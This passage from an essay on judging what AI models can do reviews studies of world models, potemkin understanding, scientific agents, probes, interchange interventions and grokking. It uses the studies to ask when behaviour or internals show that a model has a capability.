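Wu's other case concerns categories of imaginary devices. A device can have any of four features (a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge), so there are 16 possible combinations. One of six rules determines which devices belong to a category. The table shows how each rule classifies six of the combinations.

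| Rule for belonging | Charge only | Gate only | Gate, shield, charge | Trigger only | Trigger, shield, charge | Trigger, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trigger or gate, and charge | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trigger and no shield | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
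| Charge and no shield | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No two rows are the same, so these six observations are enough to identify the rule. A system that starts with "trigger and charge" and then learns "trigger or gate, and charge" will also change its prediction for a device with only a gate and a charge, which isn't among the six. It has learned a general rule, though only by choosing from a short list of candidates.

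Suppose another system can't learn from labelled devices but can read. If someone states any of the six rules in full, it stores the rule and classifies all 16 combinations correctly. This is real learning, but the system can't find a rule for itself. Proposition 2 generalises this result. A system may reliably acquire and use every target in a collection when it receives a complete description, yet fail to acquire them from observations that are sufficient to identify them. The proof again constructs such a system, which stores whatever a description specifies and ignores observations.

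Something similar happens in real language models. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences of unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math". Each word had a place on a hidden grid, and each word in the sequence was a random neighbour of the one before it. The model's weights stayed fixed, but its internal representations of the words shifted to reflect the grid.

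In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such a map. After the sequence of words, they gave the model examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked it to apply the rule to another word. Four open-weight models scored only about 40 per cent on a four-by-four grid, where the rules were to move one or two places down. For the one-place rule, naming any word seen next to the given one would score about 30 per cent. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates instead, some of the models scored above 75 per cent on the same grid.

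This fits Proposition 2, but the models did form a map from their observations. Their internal states came to reflect the grid during the sequence, but reflected it less faithfully by the time the examples appeared. We should therefore credit these models with forming the map and record separately that they mostly couldn't use it. The leading reasoning models of the time, which write out long chains of thought, had limited success.

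### Five kinds of credit

Wu sets out the framework in a table, which appears here in simpler words.

| Kind of credit | What the evidence shows | What it warrants | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | An internal state responds to the same thing in different forms and affects what the system does | Recognising that thing across those forms | Learning to distinguish new things |
| Application | The system uses a rule or structure in a way known to give correct answers | Classifying and inferring throughout the range, including untested cases | Finding the rule or structure |
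| Acquisition from a description | The system repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning and using what someone describes in full | Learning from examples alone |
| Acquisition from observations | The system repeatedly learns from observations that identify the answer | Learning this way within the range of targets supported | Choosing which observations to make |
| Retention | The system keeps and reuses what it learned across stated interruptions | Remembering under those conditions | Remembering for longer, or without the same resources |

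"Leaves open" means that more evidence is needed to show the further capability, not that the system lacks it. The general adder, for instance, gets credit for applying addition to numbers of any length, but its record contains no evidence that it could learn to add in base eight from worked examples.

Wu supports the last two rows with separate constructions. In the first, two copies of the system that learns from labelled devices each get 16 chances to ask for a label. One copy asks about each combination of features once and always finds the rule. The other keeps asking about the device with no features, which every rule excludes, so it learns nothing. Both copies learn equally well from observations chosen by someone else. In the second, for retention, two systems have learned the same rule and answer every question alike, but one erases what it learned when the session ends.

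The rows aren't successive stages, since one system could keep a map for years without being able to make one, and another could make excellent maps but lose them overnight.

### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

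Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature (a direction in a model's internal activity that represents something) that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, or tracks a changing situation, as the network Othello-GPT tracks the board during a game of Othello. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a procedure that produces them. A small network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, learned such a procedure.

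They also distinguish crystallised understanding of principles, which a model acquired in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it find a new principle while working on a problem. They think language models have more trouble with the fluid kind. Wu accepts the distinction but would divide the fluid kind in two, because a model can pick up a new principle during a conversation either by reading a statement of it or by inferring it from examples. In Wu's table, the bridge feature is evidence of tracking, and the network's modular addition is evidence of application.

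### Many mechanisms at once

A model may also use several mechanisms for one task. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that range from memorised text to general procedures and mostly run in parallel. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out from the last digits that it ends in 5, which leaves 95. None of the four adders in the introduction works like this, and neither pathway could add on its own.

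Mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that carry out a procedure together) that correctly distinguishes logically valid arguments from invalid ones. But other mechanisms respond to whether the premises are plausible, and they can outweigh the circuit. This makes the model less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises, such as one about apples being institutions.

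*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) warns against two inferences that this arrangement makes unsafe. The first is that a model doesn't understand a task because a crude shortcut contributed to its answer. The shortcut may be a useful part of a reliable combination, as in the sum above. The second is that, because a good circuit is idle in some cases, nothing good is at work in those cases. The paper cites a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, discouraging each search from reusing connections found earlier. The study found several sufficient sets with little overlap.

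They therefore ask whether the model has a suitable mechanism, whether it activates and correctly applies that mechanism in the case at hand, whether the mechanism controls the output, and across what range of cases these conditions are met. They call the mechanism's accuracy and generality the depth of the model's understanding, and the reliability with which it governs behaviour its hold. A model with deep understanding but a weak hold can produce the same patchy results as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold.

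A model trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan gave legal turns 99 per cent of the time, but when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its outputs, the map contained impossible streets. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's internal states and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from those states, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, when the taxi was there. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from there.

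The model had difficulty keeping track of where it was. On long journeys, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakened and the signal for a wrong one could override it. Strengthening the correct signal throughout the journey raised the share of routes without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. In a harder test with forced detours, it raised the success rate only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so most of the failures remained. Finding the way to the destination was a separate part of the capability. Without its internal compass, which encodes the direction of the destination, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

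Wu's map users never have this problem, because each question includes their starting point. The taxi model suggests that the table needs at least one more row, for working out which part of a map applies. Wu doesn't claim that the five rows are complete.

### Does a record say what a capability is?

Wu deliberately leaves the constitutive question aside. The table shows what evidence entitles someone to claim, and people with different theories of concepts can all use it. Wu admits that this neutrality has a drawback, because without a theory of what gives a representation its content, the claim that a system represents something doesn't imply any minimum set of abilities. The table also wouldn't settle the argument over Block's conversation machine, because two people could agree on everything the machine does and how it does it, and still disagree about whether it thinks.

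Queloz and Beckmann do answer the question in the case of understanding. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states correspond, not by accident, to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and its steps use this correspondence. On this view mechanism matters, but understanding comes in degrees and doesn't require the human mechanism. The table adder would presumably have very shallow understanding at best, because nothing in it corresponds to tens, units or carrying.

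Their main argument is that people can't avoid asking whether a model understands. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case. She can't judge whether to trust its diagnosis from a score of 95 per cent on a medical benchmark, since the model might have relied on shortcuts. Its record on similar cases doesn't help much either, because which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. She needs to know whether the process behind the answer tracks how diseases cause symptoms, and they argue that this is the same as asking whether the model understands.

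This is a good reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't show that understanding consists in having the right mechanism. As noted in the introduction, people who think only behaviour matters also have reason to look inside.

Crediting mechanisms that don't control the output is also risky, because after any failure a model's defender could say that a sound mechanism was present but inactive or outweighed by others. We should believe this only if someone finds the mechanism and shows that strengthening it improves the results. Rai and colleagues did this for a task that involves balancing parentheses. By amplifying the reliable mechanisms, they raised the models' accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

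### Does an imaginary map user prove anything about real models?

The map user fails to learn because Wu designed it that way, and nobody has shown that any particular language model resembles it. If a model does well on a huge variety of tasks, the best explanation might be that it can learn, and scientists don't usually abandon a good explanation just because someone can imagine an alternative.

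Wu agrees that the propositions show only that one capability doesn't guarantee another, and that they can't defeat a well-supported explanation. But the map user and the mapmaker give the same answers to every question about the old map, so those answers can't favour the explanation that a system can learn. Support has to come from other evidence, such as how the system learns, how it developed, or how it performs when it has to learn something new.

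We have plenty of such support with people, because related human abilities tend to develop together. Someone who reads maps expertly, for example, can probably sketch one. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this background knowledge doesn't carry over to language models, whose abilities may depend on separate mechanisms. In one case they cite, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme requires the first and third lines to rhyme, but paired "out" with "soft" when asked to complete such a poem. Asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said no. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the error would almost certainly have avoided it. So when a language model uses a rule skillfully, that is weaker evidence that it could have found the rule than it would be for a person.

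## Can behavioural tests tell a mechanism from an imitation?

A tester cannot tell Wu's map user from the mapmaker by asking about the map they share. People who trust behavioural tests can reply that these questions were too narrow, and that asking each to map a new town would have exposed the map user. They think an imitation always fails somewhere and that a broad enough test will find the failure. Their opponents answer that different processes can produce the same outputs, as when general-purpose models nearly matched Centaur's score by reading the outcomes in advance.

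An imitation can make legal moves in a game almost every time without keeping track of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. Suppose a program ignores the board and picks a column at random. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, any given column is full in only one in 1,001 of the possible positions, so the program's next move is legal about 99.9 per cent of the time.

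The Myhill–Nerode theorem supports behavioural testing. It implies that if a system has a finite number of states, none of them redundant, then for any two states some sequence of moves is allowed from one and not from the other. A test that distinguishes the two states therefore always exists, but it may be long. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest such sequence has four moves, so a tester who checks only the next move cannot tell the boards apart.

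### Changing the conditions

Vafa and colleagues trained networks like those used in language models to give directions in Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, a second from 31 million shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks. When asked for routes between new pairs of places, each model gave valid ones at least 96 per cent of the time. Of the first model's routes, 97 per cent were the shortest possible.

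The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, street lengths varied | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
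| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The models trained on shortest routes gave excellent ordinary directions, but they evidently couldn't work out another way, as a driver who knew the streets would. The random-walk model did much better, but its success rate fell to 51 per cent when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

But a system can fail under changed conditions for more than one reason. As the previous section described, Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the random-walk model, which often failed because it lost track of its position. The lowest-ranked turn nearly always leads away from the destination, so these detours left the taxi far from its goal late in a long journey, which almost never happened in training. The models trained on shortest routes do seem to lack a map. The researchers could reliably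 tell from these models' internal states whether the taxi was at a particular intersection for only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections, compared with nearly all for the random-walk model. The detour test therefore ranked the models correctly but couldn't show why the best one failed.

Later models have done better on the same city. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from adding layers. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that learning to predict several turns at once makes a model trained on shortest routes more robust, although its test gave each turn only a 1 per cent chance of a detour. Beckmann and colleagues used a harsher test and found that a narrower model trained on random walks succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for the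 original.

### Comparing answers that should agree

A driver at an intersection has the same options whichever route she took to get there. To test their models for consistency, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the models trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and 0.05.

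This weakness persisted when Beckmann and colleagues tested the narrower model that handled detours better. It scored 0.52, the same as the original did in their tests. But they also found that a model can score low even when its internal states correctly represent where two routes meet. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected in the original model, the internal states gave the correct meeting point after both routes. The model still failed the test on 94 of those pairs because of problems further along the continuation.

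Testers can ask a language model to define a concept and then to apply it. GPT-4o's failed ABAB rhyme, mentioned in the previous section, comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which is named after Potemkin villages, said to be façades with nothing behind them.

The paper first explains that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each produces a pattern of errors. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. If F_h is the set of ways people interpret a concept, a good exam has enough questions that no incorrect interpretation in F_h would produce a perfect score. The exam is also valid for language models if their set of interpretations, F_l, is the same as F_h. If F_l contains misunderstandings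 that people don't have, a model could pass the exam with one of them.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, write new examples, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The "potemkin rate", which is based on the share of wrong answers, was 0.55 for recognising and 0.40 for both writing and editing. The models got about 28 per cent of the recognition questions wrong, but the researchers doubled that error rate so that guessing, which would get half of the questions right, would score 1.

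They also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, 1.5 per cent. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded its own answers, so consistency on one test does not guarantee consistency on another.

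The main criticism, made in the forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, is that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply. The post also accuses the researchers of inflating the error rates by doubling them, but it wrongly halves all three figures when the researchers had doubled only the first.

The missing comparison undermines the paper's claim that such combinations of answers are "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". It matters less to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model that defines a concept well can also use it. For these models, from 2024 and early 2025, a good definition was only weak evidence that they could use the concept. The exam was only slightly better at predicting further success when it required some correct classifications as well as a definition.

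### Studying the mistakes

Mistakes can help distinguish between processes that produce the same correct answers. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes and found impossible streets. To test whether the model might know the city but make occasional random slips, they took valid routes, changed turns at random as often as the model made errors, and reconstructed a map from the result. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, which was good evidence against random slips. However, the model could still have an accurate map and sometimes mistake one intersection for another.

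A study of planetary motion also relied on mistakes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

in which the force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them. They gave the network some examples of the force, trained it to predict the rest, and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems the software found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times,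 so the examples contained enough information.

The researchers also took a network that could already choose legal moves in the board game Othello and trained it to predict the whole board. It often predicted a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept track of roughly what it needed to choose legal moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model hadn't learned about forces. One reason was that the earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use.

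| Positions available | Accuracy of reading the orbit's shape from internal states (R²) | Accuracy of reading the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Last 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network with 100 positions appears to work like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the one with two positions like Newton. The Kepler-like network had less exact information about forces but predicted orbits more accurately, so a tester who looked only at prediction scores would have preferred it.

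Fitting an ellipse is a general method for predicting undisturbed orbits, so it would be unfair to call the Kepler-like network an imitation. But if a collision knocks a planet onto a new path, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions will mix the old path with the new. A Newtonian network, which uses only the last two positions, can predict the new path once it has two positions on it. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian method would carry over better to unfamiliar situations. A collision test could distinguish the two networks, but a tester would probably think of it only after guessing what the two methods were.

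Chatbots had difficulty with a small version of the force task, even though Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in their training data. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only "outcome". For any one planet, the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, so a model that used this relationship could have calculated the remaining forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models may have had the law but failed to recognise that it applied, so the poor predictions aren't evidence that they lacked it.

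### Reading the reasoning

When agents write out their reasoning, a tester can examine it as well as their answers. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding reagents and watching for changes. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and each model was tested with two scaffolds.

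The best agents were nearly perfect at some of the routine procedures, but none reached 60 per cent on the hardest chemical identification tasks. To study how the agents worked, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of their written records. On 25 records that people also labelled, its labels agreed with theirs 95.7 per cent of the time. In 68 per cent of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a claim after evidence had contradicted that claim in only 26 per cent.

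The 68 per cent is a share of records, not of all the evidence the agents collected. The rate was highest in routine tasks, at 82 per cent, where agents generally did best, and 60 per cent in tasks that called for hypotheses. Ignoring a result may do little harm when an agent is following a reliable procedure. An agent may also use a result without mentioning it in the written record.

The choice of scaffold made little difference to success. In the researchers' statistical analysis, it accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone won't repair the reasoning. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because both scaffolds ran much the same loop and differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests for tools. The figures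 on ignored evidence also come from only one scaffold.

Newer models show a similar gap between results and reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts at unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions, although it had wrongly written that clicking teleported its character. The next level depended on matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus never recovered. A tester could have predicted the trouble from its reasoning after the first level, but not from the score, which showed only a win. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning under the normal test settings, so ARC Prize studied it in a special mode that asked for fuller explanations.

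### What a perfect score leaves open

In their paper on taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model identifies exactly the legal next moves after every possible sequence of moves, it has recovered the rules of its world. The paper defines recovery by which sequences the model accepts, so an enormous lookup table would also qualify. We can therefore use a perfect score over the whole range to predict what a system will do there, which may be enough for someone planning a taxi service, but not to determine how the system does it.

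The general adder and the binary adder, for example, give the correct answer to every sum, so correct answers can't distinguish them, but their mistakes could. If the general adder misses one carry, its answer is too low by 10, 100 or another power of ten, so it might print 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. If the binary adder misses one carry, its answer is too low by 2, 4, 8 or another power of two, and never by 10. A tester might learn more by overloading the two machines until they make mistakes than by giving them another million sums. If they never make mistakes, the tester will have to look inside the machines.

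## Can examining a model's internals show how much of a mechanism is there?

Anyone who looked inside the general adder and the binary adder could tell them apart, even if neither ever made a mistake. A trained network is much harder to read. Its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, and none of them has a label such as "carry 1". Researchers have to find out what information the numbers contain, whether the network uses it, and how.

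### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from a network's internal state. To look for the carried 1, they would run a model on thousands of sums, record its state each time, and train the probe to predict which sums involved a carry. If the probe predicts accurately on sums that weren't in its training data, the state contains information about carrying.

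The model may not use the information a probe finds. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A powerful enough probe can also compute the information itself. If the model's state holds only the digits 6 and 9, the probe could add them and detect a carry that the model never computed.

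This matters when researchers use probes to measure competence. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2025) probed models for their grasp of the form and meaning of sentences, and compared the results with ordinary tests. They concluded that training models to follow instructions improves their performance but hardly changes their competence. That is plausible, but a probe shows only that the information a competent speaker would need is available inside the model. Wu treats such a result as real evidence about what a state encodes, but requires other evidence to conclude that the model uses the information.

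An intervention can provide that support. If researchers set the carry to 0 and the model prints 85 for 36 + 59, as in the introduction's example, they know that it uses the carry. But they still don't know how it worked out the carry or how it added the carry to the tens. They can try to find out with a circuit analysis, which involves tracing which components produce the carry, which ones read it, and what they do with it.

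### Board positions in Othello-GPT

In the best-known early example, *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues combined probes with interventions to study a small network trained on the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. The lists didn't show the board or state the rules, but only about 0.01 per cent of the network's predicted moves were illegal.

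The researchers trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent when they read the states of an untrained network. The researchers then altered the network's state so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, and compared the network's next predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted as errors. The network made an average of 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't just have been recalling positions from its training.

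Simpler probes, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in a state, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that such probes could be more than 99 per cent accurate when trained to classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whose disc is on a square matters more than its colour. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

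According to Wu, Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. The interventions support this for one small world, the Othello board. They don't show how the network computes the board from the moves, or how much of a far larger world a language model represents.

### Swapping part of a sum

Geiger and colleagues used causal abstraction to test for a whole algorithm, not just one state. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables can be matched with parts of the network's state so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part.

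Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first works out a + b and then adds c. To test this, researchers choose a place in the network that might hold a + b. They run the network on 2 + 6 + 9 and record the state at that place. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the state there with the recorded one. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now add 8 and 3 and print 11. This test is called an interchange intervention.

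| What the copied state supplies | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| a only | 2 + 2 + 3 | 7 |
| a + b | 2 + 6 + 3 | 11 |
| b + c | 1 + 6 + 9 | 16 |
| The whole sum | 2 + 6 + 9 | 17 |

Researchers need to repeat the test with many pairs of inputs, because different hypotheses can predict the same output for a single pair. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method by copying a state from 4 + 5 + 6 into 1 + 2 + 3, for which the hypothesis predicts 12. But the network would also print 12 if the copied state supplied b + c, because each number in the first sum is three more than its counterpart in the second.

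The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. As Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define it, for a set D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s,

accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ 1[network(b, s) = algorithm(b, s)].

The term in square brackets is 1 if the two outputs match after the swap and 0 if they don't. If they match for 80 of 100 pairs, the score is 0.8. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the score as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully describes the model, so the score is a natural measure of partial implementation.

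Information is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers often can't swap only a few of them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version of the method that converts the state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back. A computer can search for the conversion that gives the best match. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this approach to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters.

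### What a score of 0.8 can hide

A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the mechanism is present, or even necessarily that the network follows the algorithm for 80 per cent of inputs. Suppose the network adds a and b first for some inputs and uses another method for the rest, and a swap succeeds only if both inputs belong to the first group. If that group contains 80 per cent of inputs, swaps will succeed for only 64 per cent of random pairs (0.8 × 0.8). To score 0.8, the network would have to add a and b first for about 89 per cent of inputs.

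Another network might get the same score because it uses the algorithm for every input but stores a + b so imprecisely that one swap in five goes wrong. Researchers can often distinguish the two cases by checking which pairs failed. If the failures all involve particular numbers, the network probably has the mechanism for a limited range, as the three-digit adder does. If they are scattered at random, imprecise storage is more likely.

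Pîslar and colleagues found mixed scores in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to the fourth layer, swaps could replace each number separately, so the network hadn't yet added any of them. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the hypothesis that the network had added the first two numbers fitted better than the hypotheses for other pairs, but only partly. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined several simple algorithms, each explaining some of the inputs. Researchers can choose to cover fewer inputs to make the combined explanation more accurate.

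The hypothesis that some part of the state determines the total scored perfectly at every layer. But this is true of almost any network that adds correctly, so the score gives no information about how the network adds. A more detailed hypothesis can be more informative even if its score is modest.

The score also depends on how easily the outputs could match by chance. If the only possible answers are yes and no, random guessing would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.8 is 60 per cent of the way from guessing to perfection. And if 80 of 100 pairs sampled at random match, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.87.

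A low score is evidence against the algorithm being tested, but the network may have the capability through a different one. For example, a network that always added b and c first would score poorly on the hypothesis that it starts with a + b, but it would still have a complete method for adding three numbers.

### If the matching is free, anything matches

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a fixed set of states). For example, a machine might alternate between states A and B for seven minutes. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the others B. Under this labelling, the rock goes through the same sequence as the machine, ABABABA.

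Chalmers replied that an implementation must also match what the computation would have done in other circumstances, the same requirement that the section on simulation described for Searle's wall. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he admitted that this isn't quite enough for machines without inputs, because any object containing a clock and a dial would still implement every such machine. He therefore also required the computation's state to have several parts, each matched with a separate part of the object.

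In interchange interventions, researchers change the state and see what happens, which seems to meet Chalmers's demand. But the problem returns if the translation into new coordinates can be as complicated as researchers like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under its assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task.

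The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states at every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that would produce it. An unlimited translation can then recover the input from the state and calculate any intermediate value the algorithm requires. After the swap, it can choose a state that makes the rest of the network output the predicted answer. In effect, the translation does the computation that is attributed to the network, much as the checker did the arithmetic for the random model in the guessing scaffold.

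Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even with networks that can't do the task. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which name appears twice and chooses the other. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched perfectly even in models with random weights. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation gave nearly perfect scores throughout its training.

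### Restrictions that make the score informative

Researchers usually allow only linear translations, which can rotate the state but can't bend it. In the same experiment, the score with a linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as we'd expect if the score measured something in the model.

Researchers often justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store each piece of information along particular directions in their internal state. The restriction is also practical, because most layers begin by taking weighted sums of the previous state, so the next layer can easily use whatever a linear translation finds. A flexible translation may instead calculate something that the network never does. But networks also carry out nonlinear steps, and researchers have found some concepts that networks store nonlinearly,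 so a linear translation can miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues say that they can't formally justify their own inclination towards the linear hypothesis. In some cases even their linear translations scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the translations had learned part of the task themselves.

Testing on unfamiliar material requires fewer assumptions about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the translation and a different set to test it, and the score was low. A mechanism for tracking who gave what to whom should work for any names, so the translation had probably memorised facts about particular ones. An ordinary test with new sentences but familiar names hadn't revealed this.

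Researchers can also repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods of the time appeared to show brain regions responding to the people's emotions. The paper reports that probes and even causal analyses can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a model that adds three numbers, researchers could test the hypothesis that it computes a + b first against the hypothesis that it computes b + c first, then run the same search on an untrained network. If only the first hypothesis does well, and only in the trained network, a score of 0.8 is good evidence that training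 produced at least part of that mechanism.

### Addition modulo 113

If a network is small enough, researchers can study its weights directly and don't have to rely on a fitted translation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their one-layer network learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17.

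There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Much later, it suddenly got nearly all the others right too, an effect known as grokking.

The trained network turns each number into positions on several circles. It combines the positions of a and b by trigonometry, which amounts to adding angles, and then scores each possible answer c. In simplified form, the score is

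score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

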